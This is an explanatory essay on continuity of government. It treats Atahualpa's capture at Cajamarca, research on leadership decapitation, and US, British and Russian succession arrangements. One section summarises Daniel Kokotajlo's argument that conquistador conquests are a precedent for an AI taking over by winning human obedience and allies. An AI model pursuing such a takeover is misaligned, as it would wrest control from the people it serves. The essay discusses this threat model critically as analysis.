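# Continuity of government and devolved command as protection against the seizure of a state's leaders

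## Cajamarca and the four ways a state can lose its central command

Continuity of government plans are meant to keep a lawful authority able to act after an attack or disaster at the centre of a state. They rely mostly on succession and devolved command. Succession is the legal rule that sets who takes over an office, in what order and in what circumstances. Devolved command allows subordinate commanders to act on general instructions for a time without new orders from the centre.

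An attack meant to defeat a state by removing its leaders, or by cutting them off from their forces, is called decapitation. Leaders are sometimes captured rather than killed, as Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro was in 2026. The capture of Atahualpa, the ruler of the Inca empire, is an unusually clear example of what can follow. A small Spanish expedition seized him in November 1532 at Cajamarca, in the highlands of northern Peru. For eight months he gave orders from his captors' quarters, and his subjects mostly carried them out.

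### The capture

Francisco Pizarro reached Cajamarca on 15 November with 168 soldiers, the figure in *Vision at Inca Cajamarca*, a study of Inca art and power. Atahualpa was waiting outside the town. His generals had just beaten his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war, and *Reports on the Discovery of Peru*, by Francisco de Xeres, Astete and colleagues, puts the army in his camp at more than thirty thousand men. Xeres was Pizarro's secretary and an eyewitness, but like the other early witnesses he wrote from the Spanish side and relied on interpreters.

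The Incas could have stopped the expedition sooner. In his *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo*, Pizarro's brother Hernando admits that defenders could very easily have held the mountain passes on the way up. Atahualpa later explained that one of his captains had told him two hundred men would be enough to beat the Spaniards.

On 16 November Pizarro hid his men in the halls around the town square, with orders to take the emperor alive. Atahualpa arrived late in the day on a litter. Hernando counted five or six thousand men with him, carrying only slings, stones and small darts under their shirts. A friar came out with a book and spoke about the Christian faith. Atahualpa threw the book down and demanded the return of everything the Spaniards had taken in his land. The Spaniards then fired their guns and their horsemen charged. The fight lasted about half an hour and killed some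 two thousand people, including the nobles who carried the litter and several of the emperor's councillors. Pizarro got a cut on the hand from one of his own men while shielding Atahualpa.

Hernando writes that the Inca camp was still as full the next morning as if nobody were missing. Pizarro told the soldiers there to go home, and no counter-attack followed.

### Eight months of orders

In captivity, Atahualpa kept his wives, his servants and the ceremony of his court. Chiefs came to kiss his hands and feet. When Pizarro raised reports of troops gathering nearby, Atahualpa replied that there was "no one who would move without his permission". He had reason to exaggerate, since he wanted his captors to stop worrying about a rescue, but later events mostly support his claim.

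Atahualpa was afraid the Spaniards would kill him, so he offered them a ransom. Within two months, he promised, he would fill a room 22 feet by 17 with gold objects to a line about one and a half times a man's height, and fill the same room twice over with silver. He sent the orders through the empire's own relay runners, who could carry a message to Cuzco, the capital, in five days. Sancho (1917), in *An Account of the Conquest of Peru*, puts the gold at more than 1.3 million pesos after refining. His translator warns that Sancho, one of Pizarro's secretaries, bent the truth to restore Pizarro's standing with the Spanish emperor, but he had less reason to do so when reporting the treasure.

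Letting the Spaniards travel freely perhaps did the Inca state more harm than losing the gold. Pizarro sent three soldiers to Cuzco, escorted by a brother of Atahualpa, with authority to take possession of the city for Spain. The Inca general Quizquiz held Cuzco with a large garrison. The soldiers behaved badly enough to risk their lives, but Quizquiz followed the emperor's instructions and left them alone, and they carried off hundreds of gold plates torn from the walls of a temple. Meanwhile, Hernando Pizarro rode to the coast and back through the mountains with about twenty horsemen and a few foot soldiers. Towns along the road fed the party and supplied porters, and at one river the guards let them use a bridge normally reserved for lords and captains.

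Atahualpa's subjects did not always obey him. The priests at the coastal shrine of Pachacamac hid most of their treasure, although he had put their chief priest in chains to get it. Hernando also met five thousand armed men on the road. They did not attack, but he came to believe that they had gathered to kill the Spaniards.

Two of Atahualpa's decisions in captivity did harm that no later ruler could repair. The first concerned Huáscar, whom Atahualpa's generals were holding prisoner. According to a chronicle translated by Clements Markham, Pizarro asked to see Huáscar because he had heard that Huáscar was the elder brother and the rightful lord, and Atahualpa feared that the Spaniards would favour him. Huáscar was killed on the road. Xeres and colleagues record Atahualpa's claim that his captains had acted without his knowledge, but Hernando Pizarro states that Atahualpa sent the order.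 If Hernando is right, Atahualpa used his remaining power to remove the only other man with a strong claim to rule.

The other decision concerned Chalcuchimac, one of Atahualpa's best generals, who was at Jauja, on the road to Cuzco, with thirty-five thousand men by the Incas' own knotted-cord count. He hesitated, failing to meet Hernando on the road as he had promised and withdrawing across a river before the Spaniards reached Jauja. In the end he went with them to Cajamarca, where he too became a prisoner. Later historians write that Hernando persuaded him that Atahualpa had summoned him. Whether Atahualpa had done so is hard to establish now, and it was not much easier for Chalcuchimac, because any answer to a runner he sent would have come from a man in Spanish hands.

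All this gave the Spaniards time. In December ships had landed about 150 more men and 84 horses on the coast, and in April 1533 Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro marched into Cajamarca with reinforcements.

### Execution, and a successor of Pizarro's choosing

Pizarro had a notary declare the ransom settled and announced this in the square, but he kept Atahualpa prisoner and had him strangled a few weeks later. History Today's *The Murder of an Emperor* dates the killing to 26 July 1533; older accounts give 29 August. Some later writers describe a full trial, but the article finds little sign of one in the eyewitness accounts, which show a good deal of fear and panic.

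The Spaniards justified executing Atahualpa by accusing him of a plot. Sancho writes that Atahualpa had called up fifty thousand men from Quito, in the north, to burn the Spaniards in their quarters. This is the most doubtful part of his narrative, since it excuses the execution. Sancho also writes that the troops stood ready, and that Atahualpa held them back only because he and Chalcuchimac were prisoners.

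Pizarro then assembled the chiefs and gave them a new ruler, a brother of Atahualpa known to historians as Túpac Huallpa. Sancho explains that these people were used to obeying a single lord, and that without one each chief would have rebelled separately, causing the Spaniards great trouble. The chiefs answered that they would obey this man or anyone else Pizarro gave them, and each offered a white plume as a sign of vassalage. The new emperor died within months. Pizarro quickly gave both factions hope of choosing his successor, letting Chalcuchimac believe that Atahualpa's son would rule and telling the nobles of Cuzco that they could have the lord they wanted. Soon afterwards he had Chalcuchimac burned alive.

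The generals still at large fought the Spaniards once Atahualpa was dead. Quizquiz defended Cuzco in November 1533 and lost it. He then attacked the Spanish garrison at Jauja and fought his way north, where his own exhausted men killed him in 1535. Rumiñawi, the third of Atahualpa's leading generals, burned Quito rather than hand it over. The Spaniards caught and killed him, also in 1535.

The armies were willing to resist and had been far from Cajamarca all along, but they did not use either advantage when it would have counted most, in the months when Pizarro had fewer than two hundred men. Atahualpa's death in the square might not have saved the empire. His generals would have had to find a new ruler in the middle of an invasion, with Huáscar alive in their custody and half the country on Huáscar's side, and they might well have turned on each other. But a dead emperor could not have sent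 the gold, protected the three soldiers in Cuzco or given Chalcuchimac a reason to come to Cajamarca. The Incas had no rule that an emperor in enemy hands should no longer be obeyed, and no agreed person to obey instead.

### Why Peru is a messy test

Civil war had already divided the Inca empire when Pizarro arrived. Smallpox had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in the mid-1520s. Huáscar took the throne in Cuzco, but most of the royal army was in the north, and its veterans and generals stayed loyal to his half-brother Atahualpa, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Inca Civil War*. The two men came from royal lines that had competed for several generations. By the time the Spaniards reached Cajamarca, Atahualpa's forces had destroyed the city of Tumipampa, killed its people, taken Cuzco, and put his own governors in the conquered towns.

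Many of Atahualpa's subjects saw him as an occupier. Sancho reports that the people of Jauja lined the road to welcome the Spaniards because they expected them to drive out Atahualpa's army. They pointed out soldiers in hiding and helped to kill them. The nobles of Cuzco gave the Spaniards intelligence. Some of what looks like a state collapsing without its leader was one side in a civil war accepting Spanish help, which no rule about captured emperors would have prevented.

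These complications help explain why the conquest succeeded, but they explain much less about how Quizquiz and Chalcuchimac behaved. Both men belonged to Atahualpa's faction, commanded intact armies and had good reason to want the Spaniards gone.

### The four losses

A state can lose its centre in four ways, and they differ in what reaches the people further down.

| Loss | What subordinates receive | Nearest case in Peru |
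|---|---|---|
| Leaders killed | Silence, then news of the death | Atahualpa after his execution |
| Leaders cut off | Silence, though the leader is alive | Huáscar, held where his followers could not hear from him |
| Leaders captured and still giving orders | Real orders that serve the captor | Atahualpa from November 1532 until his death |
| Leaders imitated | False orders that look real | No clear case; the summons to Chalcuchimac comes closest |

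Planners can prepare for a leader's silence. A deputy can take over once the leader's death is confirmed, and a commander who has heard nothing for a set time can fall back on instructions issued before the attack. These plans have hard problems, such as that the silence may be due to a broken radio, but the subordinate has at least noticed that something is wrong.

When a leader is captured or impersonated, orders keep coming, so subordinates don't get the warning that silence would give. The two cases need different remedies. Checking that a message comes from its named sender will expose an impostor, but it would have passed every order Atahualpa sent from Cajamarca, because he did issue them. To refuse those orders, a general would have needed grounds for holding that Atahualpa, though still emperor, no longer had the right to command.

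### The conquest as a precedent for AI

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo drew a different lesson from the same events. He grouped Pizarro with Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three started with a tiny share of the resources of the powers they attacked, knew little about the places they were entering, and quarrelled with their own side. Kokotajlo thought their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not by a wide margin. He argued that if people could do this, an AI that starts small might take over the world without godlike powers, and that the idea is less implausible than critics suppose.

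In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo describes takeover as largely a matter of getting people to obey you. In this account, the conqueror offers a better rallying point than rival claimants, wins a fight, gains allies from it and uses them in the next one.

He hedged the argument from the start, saying that he was not a historian, that he had not studied the cases in detail, and that they were suggestive but proved nothing about AI. Readers' main objection was that he had underrated disease. He responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories, without explaining there what had changed his mind. His best reply is the case of Afonso, who won without plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he had more support from home.

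Disunity among the conquered is a related difficulty. Commenters on the talk pointed out that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to one another and sought allies against each other, and Kokotajlo himself estimated that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. The caveat seems to apply to Peru, at least, where an epidemic left the throne vacant and the war over the succession gave Pizarro allies.

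The part of the story that matters for continuity of government requires only that a captor holds the person everyone obeys and that subordinates have no accepted reason to stop obeying. It does not depend on Kokotajlo's full argument. Whether any of this applies to AI is a separate question.

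## Judging how far a state depends on its leader

Before spending anything on protecting a state's leadership, a planner needs some idea of what losing the leader would do. The effect varies greatly between states. Athens lost Pericles to plague during a war with Sparta and elected someone else, whereas German resistance collapsed almost as soon as Hitler was dead. Losing a leader may bring down the government, freeze the armed forces for a few days, or cause a policy to lapse while everything else carries on. Any of these can happen without the others, but most of the evidence concerns changes of regime.

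### Warden's five rings

John Warden, a US Air Force colonel, argued for striking at leaders in *The Enemy as a System* (1995). He pictured an enemy country as five concentric rings. The leadership is in the middle, surrounded by essentials such as energy, then infrastructure, then the population, with the armed forces in the field on the outside. An army has to fight through the outer ring, but aircraft can fly over it and hit the centre. Warden compared the leadership to a brain and expected attacks on it to cause at least "strategic paralysis", in which the enemy becomes physically unable to resist.

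Warden had already drawn up a plan on these lines. In 1990 he briefed the American commander in the Gulf on an air campaign against Iraq that, according to a U.S. Space Command paper, was expected to cause the collapse of Saddam Hussein's regime as well as his armed forces. The war drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam in power. *The Five-Ring Circus* (Pietrucha, 2015) points out that the bombing never directly hit the ruling party's leadership or its communications, and that ground troops still had to finish the campaign. So the war is a poor test of what would have happened if the bombs had hit Saddam. Pietrucha, also an Air Force colonel, objects more broadly that even dictatorships have to spread control widely to function.

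Some of the criticism may be unfair to Warden. According to a summary of his chapter in Olsen's collection *Airpower Reborn*, he did not mean to rank the inner rings above the outer ones. On this reading, planners should choose the outcome they want and work backwards to the parts of the enemy system that matter for it. This theory is more cautious, but it is hard to reconcile with his position in 1995, when he called the centre ring the most important and wanted every action aimed, at least figuratively, at the leaders.

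Jacob Stoil, a historian at the US Army War College, accepts that the rings may be a usable model but thinks their importance varies with the type of state. In War Room's *Warden's Five Rings and Regime Change in Iran* (2026), he distinguishes fragile states from robust ones. In a fragile state, the security forces have little loyalty to the system, the bureaucracy is weak, subordinates cannot act on their own initiative, and nobody has organised a succession. A state can also be fragile because it depends on the appeal of irreplaceable leaders. Killing the leaders of such states might have the effect Warden predicted.

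Stoil puts Iran, whose government survived the killing of its leaders in 2026, among the robust states. Its loyal security forces can suppress unrest in every city and rural district, so he would reverse Warden's order and attack those local forces first. He gives no example of such bombing setting off an uprising, so this part of the article is a proposal rather than a finding. His explanation of Iran's robustness is more useful to a defender, because it suggests that a government's survival may depend on district commanders and police chiefs who are little known abroad.

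### Concentration, commitment and succession

Stoil's two categories combine several factors, which Anand Toprani and Dillon Prochnicki separate into three variables in *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026).

They start with concentration of authority, meaning how much the regime needs the leader to coordinate everything. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished authority based on a leader's personal charisma from authority based on tradition or rules. Charismatic authority ends when the leader dies unless the regime has attached it to an office.

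Elites must also be committed, meaning that enough of the people who control the soldiers, police and money have their own reasons to keep the system going, such as income, belief, complicity in its crimes or the lack of anything better. Jon Alterman's *Why Decapitation Will Not Solve the United States' Iran Problem* (CSIS, 2026) similarly argues that leaders preside over networks of people who have everything to lose and will use their money and guns to stay in power. It also cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who found that more than 40 per cent of states with a foreign-imposed regime change had a civil war within ten years.

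The last variable is succession. Toprani and Prochnicki regard a tested way of transferring power as the strongest sign of resilience. They add that the result can also depend on how the war is going and whether anyone is ready to exploit the leader's removal.

Germany in 1944–45 does badly on all these criteria. The army, the SS, the party and the regional party bosses competed through their access to Hitler, and many Germans credited him personally with the regime's successes. By 1944 some senior officers had decided that he was leading the country to ruin. Hermann Göring, his designated successor, had no credibility. Germany nevertheless kept fighting while Hitler lived, and more than half of the Germans who died in the war died in its last year. After his suicide in April 1945, officials who had executed people for trying to surrender gave up, fled or killed themselves. Admiral Karl Dönitz,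 who took over, wanted only to end the war.

But Soviet troops were already in Berlin by then, so Hitler's death does not fully explain the collapse. The failed plot of 20 July 1944 is in some ways more informative. The plotters did not expect a bomb to be enough, so they also planned to mobilise the Reserve Army, disarm the SS in Paris and Prague, and install a leadership they had already chosen. Toprani and Prochnicki doubt that killing Hitler in 1940, just after the fall of France, would have brought down the regime, because its elites were then committed to it and it seemed to be winning.

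Stalin dominated the Soviet Union about as completely as Hitler dominated Germany, yet the system survived his death in 1953. Three men took over. The leadership then executed one of them, Lavrentiy Beria, and Nikita Khrushchev eventually won control, all without much bloodshed. Toprani and Prochnicki credit the depth of the Communist Party, security services that kept order, and elites who wanted the system to last. But within three years Khrushchev had denounced Stalin, released prisoners and reversed major policies, so whether the regime survived depends partly on how long after Stalin's death one judges it.

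The Soviet case does not fit the framework neatly. The only earlier transfer of power, after Lenin, had led to years of infighting, so the state had little claim to a tested succession process. Stalin also died in peacetime of natural causes, with no enemy attacking the rest of the command or waiting to exploit the gap.

A handful of cases like these can refute a sweeping claim, and the Soviet Union alone shows that a state can outlive a leader who dominates it. But the cases cannot show how much each variable matters, because every variable was unfavorable in Germany and Toprani and Prochnicki built the framework from histories whose endings they knew. They concede that Germany is their only clear case of collapse and an extreme one. They also think a planner can observe the conditions in advance, which seems optimistic for elite commitment, since officers planning a coup try to look loyal.

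### Comparing hits with misses

More cases help only if the comparison is fair. Assassination attempts on national leaders are more than twice as likely in wartime, and they are more common against autocrats than against democratic leaders. A country that loses its leader was therefore probably in trouble already, and what happens next might have happened anyway.

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found a way round this in *Hit or Miss?* (2007). They searched newspaper archives for attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, leaving out coups and plots that never led to an attack. They found 298 attempts. In 251 of them the attacker used the weapon, and 59 leaders died. Jones and Olken then compared the countries where the leader died with those where the leader survived.

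Once someone has fired a gun or planted a bomb, luck decides much of the rest. In 1939 Hitler escaped a bomb in a Munich beer hall by 13 minutes. Bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin, so he left early to catch a train. The weather had nothing to do with how stable the German state was, and that is why the comparison comes close to an experiment. Something like a coin toss, rather than the condition of the country, sorts the cases into two groups. The estimate is the difference between their average outcomes:

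β = E[y | leader killed, X] − E[y | leader survived, X]

Here y is an outcome such as a change to democracy. X stands for other factors held constant, mainly the type of weapon and the number of attempts that year. The weapon matters because guns killed the leader about 30 per cent of the time and bombs only 7 per cent.

Jones and Olken checked whether the two groups were similar in the year before the attack. Of eight measures, including democracy, war, and the leader's age and time in office, only population differed clearly, and one difference in eight could easily be due to chance. The groups may still have differed in how well bodyguards protected the leader, and a state that protects its leader well may also be good at replacing him.

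Autocracies whose leader died were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies by the following year than autocracies whose leader survived. Over the next twenty years, the share of handovers that followed the rules was 19 points higher. In democracies, the leader's death made no difference to either measure.

This fits the view that practised succession protects a system, though an average can mask important changes in individual states. Athens kept its constitution after Pericles, but it abandoned his cautious war strategy, which had depended on his personal standing, and later launched a disastrous expedition to Sicily. The effect on autocracies is also smaller than talk of decapitation suggests. Even with a 13-point difference, most are still autocracies a year later.

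The results on war are less certain. In wars that killed more than a thousand people in battle, a leader's death made continued fighting 25 percentage points less likely, but the result was only marginally significant and weakened after 1946. Smaller conflicts were 33 points more likely to intensify after a leader's death. Neither figure is a good guide to the effects of a modern air campaign, because lone attackers carried out 59 per cent of the assassination attempts, and a lone attacker does not usually kill the deputy and the defence minister as well.

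### What armed groups add

Governments often hunt insurgent and terrorist leaders, which gives researchers many more cases. In *Does Decapitation Work?*, Johnston (2012) applied the same design to 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders in a sample of 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003; 46 succeeded. Campaigns were 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed, and governments were 32 points more likely to win. Johnston still thinks removing leaders works best as part of a wider campaign.

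Jenna Jordan came to nearly the opposite conclusion. For *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), she collected 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016 in which governments targeted the leaders of terrorist groups. Groups that lost leaders were no more likely to end than groups that did not. Larger, older, Islamist and separatist groups were the most resilient. Jordan attributes their resilience to bureaucracy, popular support, and beliefs that do not depend on a particular leader to express them.

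Part of the disagreement is about which groups to count. In *Article Review 15* (2012), a reply to Johnston, Jordan notes that terrorism datasets usually include only groups that attack civilians, while Johnston's does not have that requirement. She and Bryan Price found that losing a leader matters much less once a group is more than twenty years old. Johnston found an effect at least as large in long campaigns as in shorter ones, but he defined long as more than ten years and had only 27 such observations, so the two findings may not conflict.

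The choice of comparison matters more. Jordan fairly objects that Johnston never compares his groups with ones that kept their leaders throughout, a comparison a government would need before adopting a policy of killing leaders. But her own comparison has a problem that Johnston set out to avoid: governments may go after the most dangerous groups hardest, and those groups may be the ones most likely to survive. Johnston's design is better suited to a planner on the defending side, who wants to know what changes if an attack succeeds instead of failing. Jordan says more about which organisations cope with losing a leader.

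Johnston also found that killing leaders was much more strongly associated with the end of a war than capturing them was. This is limited evidence about Atahualpa, because the result rests partly on comparisons with years in which nobody tried to kill or capture a leader, and so loses much of the advantage of the hit-or-miss design. Johnston did not record whether captured leaders went on giving orders.

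These findings carry over to states only in part, so Johnston's figures of 27 and 32 points are not forecasts for any country. Price, whose work Jordan reviews alongside Johnston's, found that terrorist groups that lost a leader were at least 3.6 times more likely to end. He argues that such groups struggle to replace leaders because they are violent, secretive, and held together by values rather than pay. Most states, by contrast, publish their rules of succession, keep records and pay their officers from a treasury. Jordan replies that many armed groups have bureaucracies too. She finds that bureaucracy helps these groups survive, which supports the comparison with states in one respect. A state whose commanders all depend on personal access to one man may be more like a guerrilla band than like neighbouring states. Even so, someone will go on governing that state's territory, whereas an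 insurgency can dissolve.

### Questions for a particular state

Several of these questions adapt the list that Toprani and Prochnicki give at the end of their article.

- Which decisions wait for the leader in person? A recent illness or long trip abroad may show whether ministries and headquarters kept working.
- When did power last change hands, and did the losers accept it? A succession law that nobody has used is weaker evidence than a handover that worked.
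- What would the heads of the army, the police and the ruling party lose if the system fell, and is the war going badly enough to change their minds?
- Is anyone, at home or abroad, organised to take over in the first few days?
- Could local commanders and police keep working without instructions from the capital?
- Which policies depend on this leader's personal standing and would probably lapse under a successor?
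- If the leader were alive in enemy hands and still sending orders, who would refuse to carry them out, and on what grounds?

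## Naming successors and keeping one of them alive

A succession rule works only if somebody on the list survives and everyone else knows who it is. It also does little if a leader is captured alive, unless someone can declare that leader unable to serve, as the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows. The United States has an unusually long list of successors and takes steps to keep some of them out of an attacker's reach.

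### The American line

The vice president is first in the US line of presidential succession and becomes president, while anyone further down only acts as president. USAGov's *Order of presidential succession* lists eighteen successors: the vice president, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, the president pro tempore of the Senate (by custom the longest-serving senator of the majority party), and then fifteen cabinet secretaries in the order Congress created their departments. Nobody below the vice president has ever had to serve.

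Earlier lists were shorter and sometimes left a president with no successor. A 1792 law listed only the president pro tempore of the Senate and the Speaker of the House after the vice president. Both posts were vacant when James Garfield died in September 1881 and Chester Arthur replaced him, so Arthur had no successor. The same thing happened to Grover Cleveland when his vice president died in 1885. The following year, Congress replaced the two congressional leaders with members of the cabinet. Harry Truman, who had no vice president for almost four years, disliked this arrangement because it let him appoint his own successor. The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 put the two congressional leaders back, ahead of the cabinet.

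The current law, in the U.S. Code's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024), sets conditions for each successor. A Speaker must resign from the House before acting as president, and a president pro tempore must resign from the Senate. A cabinet secretary automatically resigns from the cabinet post by taking the oath. Secretaries are eligible only if the Senate confirmed them before the succession passed to the cabinet and the House has not impeached them. Everyone in the line of succession must meet the constitutional requirements for the presidency. These rules suit a successor who will finish the term but work badly in a short emergency, because a Speaker who stood in for an unconscious president would lose a seat in Congress even if the president recovered within hours.

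A more worrying clause lets a Speaker or president pro tempore who becomes available later displace a cabinet secretary who is acting as president. Congress wanted to allow for a Speaker who was out of town on the day. Norman Ornstein helped set up the Continuity of Government Commission, a private group of former officials and scholars, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *25 Year Later, We Still Haven’t Dealt with the Continuity Gaps*, Ornstein (2026) argues that the clause would let a Speaker blackmail an acting president by threatening to take the job. The danger is a little narrower than he suggests, because the clause does not let a Speaker remove a president pro tempore who is already acting as president. But after a strike on Washington, the acting president might well be a cabinet secretary.

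### The designated survivor

Several times a year, almost everyone in the US presidential line of succession is in one building. Since the 1950s, administrations have kept one eligible successor, usually a cabinet secretary the president picks, at a secure, undisclosed place during the State of the Union address and similar events. In February 2026 it was Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs.

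The designated survivor has no special claim to the presidency, which passes to the highest-ranking living person in the line of succession. In 2010 the designated survivor was Shaun Donovan, the housing secretary, but Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, was at a conference in London and would have outranked him. The role is not always filled. Nobody had it at the January 2025 inauguration, although inaugurations are particularly awkward because one cabinet is leaving and the Senate has yet to confirm most of the next. The Continuity of Government Commission's *Preserving Our Institutions* (2003) opens with a hypothetical attack half an hour before a new president takes the oath.

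An invented example shows why one absentee is worth so much. Suppose a strike on a gathering has a 0.9 chance of killing every successor present. With everyone in the room, the chance of having no successor is 90 per cent, and it would still be 90 per cent if Congress added ten more names and they all attended. Now keep one successor elsewhere, with a 0.95 chance of surviving whatever happens at the gathering. The chance of having nobody becomes

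0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, or 4.5 per cent.

Multiplying the two risks is valid only if they are independent. A leak or a second missile could cause what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same thing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attackers know about a hiding place and kill everyone in it, on top of the original 5 per cent risk to each person.

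| Arrangement | Chance that no successor is left |
|---|---|
| Everyone at the gathering | 90% |
| One successor away, risks independent | 4.5% |
| One away, hiding place may be known | 13% |
| Two away in the same hiding place | 9.2% |
| Two away in separate hiding places | 1.9% |

A second designated survivor adds a great deal of protection if the two are in separate bunkers and a single leak would not reveal both locations, but only a little if they share a bunker.

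An absent successor who survives must also reach the armed forces and be accepted by them in time. If the chance of that is only 0.8, the chance of having no working successor rises from 4.5 per cent to 0.9 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or about 22 per cent. Part of the difficulty is that a successor such as the secretary of veterans affairs may have to prove their identity over a bad line.

### Moving the rest of the government

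A successor can do little without staff, records and radios. *National Continuity Policy* (2007), a White House directive signed by George W. Bush, required departments to assume that no warning would come and to spread their leaders, staff and buildings geographically. Each department needed a written order of succession, authority delegated in advance, and an alternate site that could be running within 12 hours and keep essential work going for up to 30 days. The directive limits the term "continuity of government" to the executive branch. Congress and the courts make their own plans, which the White House coordinates but does not control.

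The president also sets the government's readiness level. The *National Continuity Policy Implementation Plan* (2007) lays out the four levels in a matrix. Level 4 applies in ordinary peacetime. At level 3, which applies during a State of the Union address, some officials must tell a watch office where they are. At level 2, staff deploy to relocation sites at four hours' notice, and at level 1 the government moves into fully staffed bunkers. Each agency has an emergency relocation group, a list of people who leave for a particular site as the level rises.

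The best-known government bunkers date from the Cold War. Mount Weather, in Virginia, is for civilian leaders, and Raven Rock, inside a mountain in Pennsylvania, is a reserve headquarters for the military. Congress had its own bunker under the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in West Virginia, until a newspaper revealed it in 1992 and the government gave it up. The Greenbrier was several hours from Washington by road, and a Soviet missile could have reached Washington in about half an hour, so the bunker would have been useful only if Congress had left before the war started.

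Aircraft avoid the problem of a fixed location. The US Air Force has four E-4B command posts, converted Boeing 747s from which a president or defence secretary could direct the armed forces, and keeps at least one ready to take off. From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command kept a command aircraft in the air at all times with a general aboard. But an aircraft still has to pick up the president or defence secretary, and the airfield may be a target.

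An attack may not leave time to move people. The alternative, which officials call devolution, transfers authority to staff who already work in another city, and they take over the department's essential duties. The 2007 White House directive required plans for both relocation and devolution. Yet a later framework for federal agencies, the *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), describes a shift away from relying on enough warning to relocate. Apparently many agencies were still planning to relocate about sixteen years after a president told them to assume no warning.

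Continuity policy has kept changing since then. The White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025) refers to a new continuity policy that Joe Biden signed on his last full day in office. Two months later, in the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, Donald Trump ordered a review of that policy, with recommendations due within 180 days. The order also called for a published resilience strategy, but it did not require the continuity review to be published. The strategy came out about a year late, as the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026). It calls for distributing command and coordination across the regions of the United States so that the president can always carry out the duties of the office. It does not specify who would hold what authority in the regions.

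### Britain and Russia

Britain has no statutory line of succession to the prime minister. A deputy prime minister, when there is one, has no right to succeed. If a prime minister dies, the monarch appoints whoever can command a majority in the House of Commons, which in practice means whoever the governing party will accept. After an assassin killed Spencer Perceval in 1812, his cabinet carried on while politicians negotiated over a successor, and Lord Liverpool took office four weeks later. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care in April 2020, the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, stood in because Johnson had asked him to.

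This is less reckless than it sounds, because British ministers decide most important matters collectively, and Acts of Parliament usually give powers to "the Secretary of State" without specifying which one, so a surviving secretary of state can lawfully sign for a dead colleague. But some senior politicians still have to survive for the monarch to consult about a new prime minister. In October 1984 the IRA bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher and much of her cabinet were staying for a party conference, killing five people. Thatcher survived, but a bigger explosion would have left Elizabeth II to work out, probably within hours, which of the remaining politicians the Commons would support.

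Russia's constitution names only one successor, the prime minister, who takes over under Article 92 whenever the president cannot carry out the duties of the office. If the president has left office permanently, an election must follow within three months. An acting president may not dissolve the lower house, call a referendum or propose constitutional amendments. Boris Yeltsin handed his powers to Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin for about a day during heart surgery in 1996. When Yeltsin resigned on the last day of 1999, Prime Minister Vladimir Putin became acting president, and he won the election in March.

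Russia's constitution names no successor to the president after the prime minister, and both offices are in Moscow. The rule is well suited to illness or resignation. If an attack killed both leaders, the security services and the remaining ministers would have to improvise, and the need to hold a national election in wartime would make this harder.

### Who belongs on the list

The length of the list is the easiest choice to get wrong. A long list guards against ordinary vacancies, such as those of 1881 and 1885, and against an attack that kills a few people. The main advantages of a short list are better-qualified successors and less doubt about who is in charge. Presidents do not choose an agriculture secretary with war leadership in mind, and a commander who has to establish whether eleven other people are dead may hesitate to obey the twelfth. As the invented example showed, extra names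 add almost no protection when the people named are in the same building. A list of six people in four cities would probably be safer than the present list of eighteen.

Truman favored legislators as successors because voters, rather than the president, had chosen them. The main legal objection is that the Constitution lets Congress name an "Officer" as successor, which many scholars read as excluding members of Congress. No court has had to decide the question. The political objection is that the Speaker may belong to the other party, so killing the president and vice president could reverse the result of an election, which might tempt an assassin. Cabinet secretaries would keep the same party in power and already know the government's business, but they are unelected presidential appointees.

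A successor far from the capital is the most likely to survive but the least likely to know what is going on. The first Continuity of Government Commission tried to solve this problem. Ornstein recalls that it proposed dropping the legislators, keeping only the attorney general and the secretaries of state, defence and the treasury, and adding distinguished people whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm. These people could live anywhere, and the administration would keep them briefed. A later report by Ornstein and his colleague John Fortier would also remove the legislators but, according to Election Law Blog, would leave succession solely to the cabinet. That is simpler and removes the constitutional doubt, but it puts the whole line back in Washington.

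A published order of succession, whoever is on it, makes it harder for an enemy to install a successor of its choosing, as Pizarro did in Peru. An enemy trying this in Washington would need a candidate whom the statute already favoured, though the displacement clause leaves some room for rival claims.

### Two emergencies in which every successor survived

On 30 March 1981 John Hinckley shot Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel. While surgeons operated, the vice president, George H. W. Bush, was flying over Texas in an aircraft without a secure voice link to the White House. Reporters asked a press officer who was running the government, and he could not tell them. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, hurried to the briefing room, where he announced "I am in control here" after describing the order of authority as president, vice president and secretary of state.

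He had left out the Speaker and the president pro tempore. But he also said he was acting only until Bush returned, and he was the senior cabinet member in the building. The line of succession did not apply that afternoon anyway, because the vice president was alive and nobody had transferred any power to him. Haig also told the reporters the armed forces had not gone on higher alert, while the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was moving bomber crews closer to their planes. The two men argued about it afterwards in the Situation Room. Bush reached the White House at about seven, roughly four and a half hours after the shooting.

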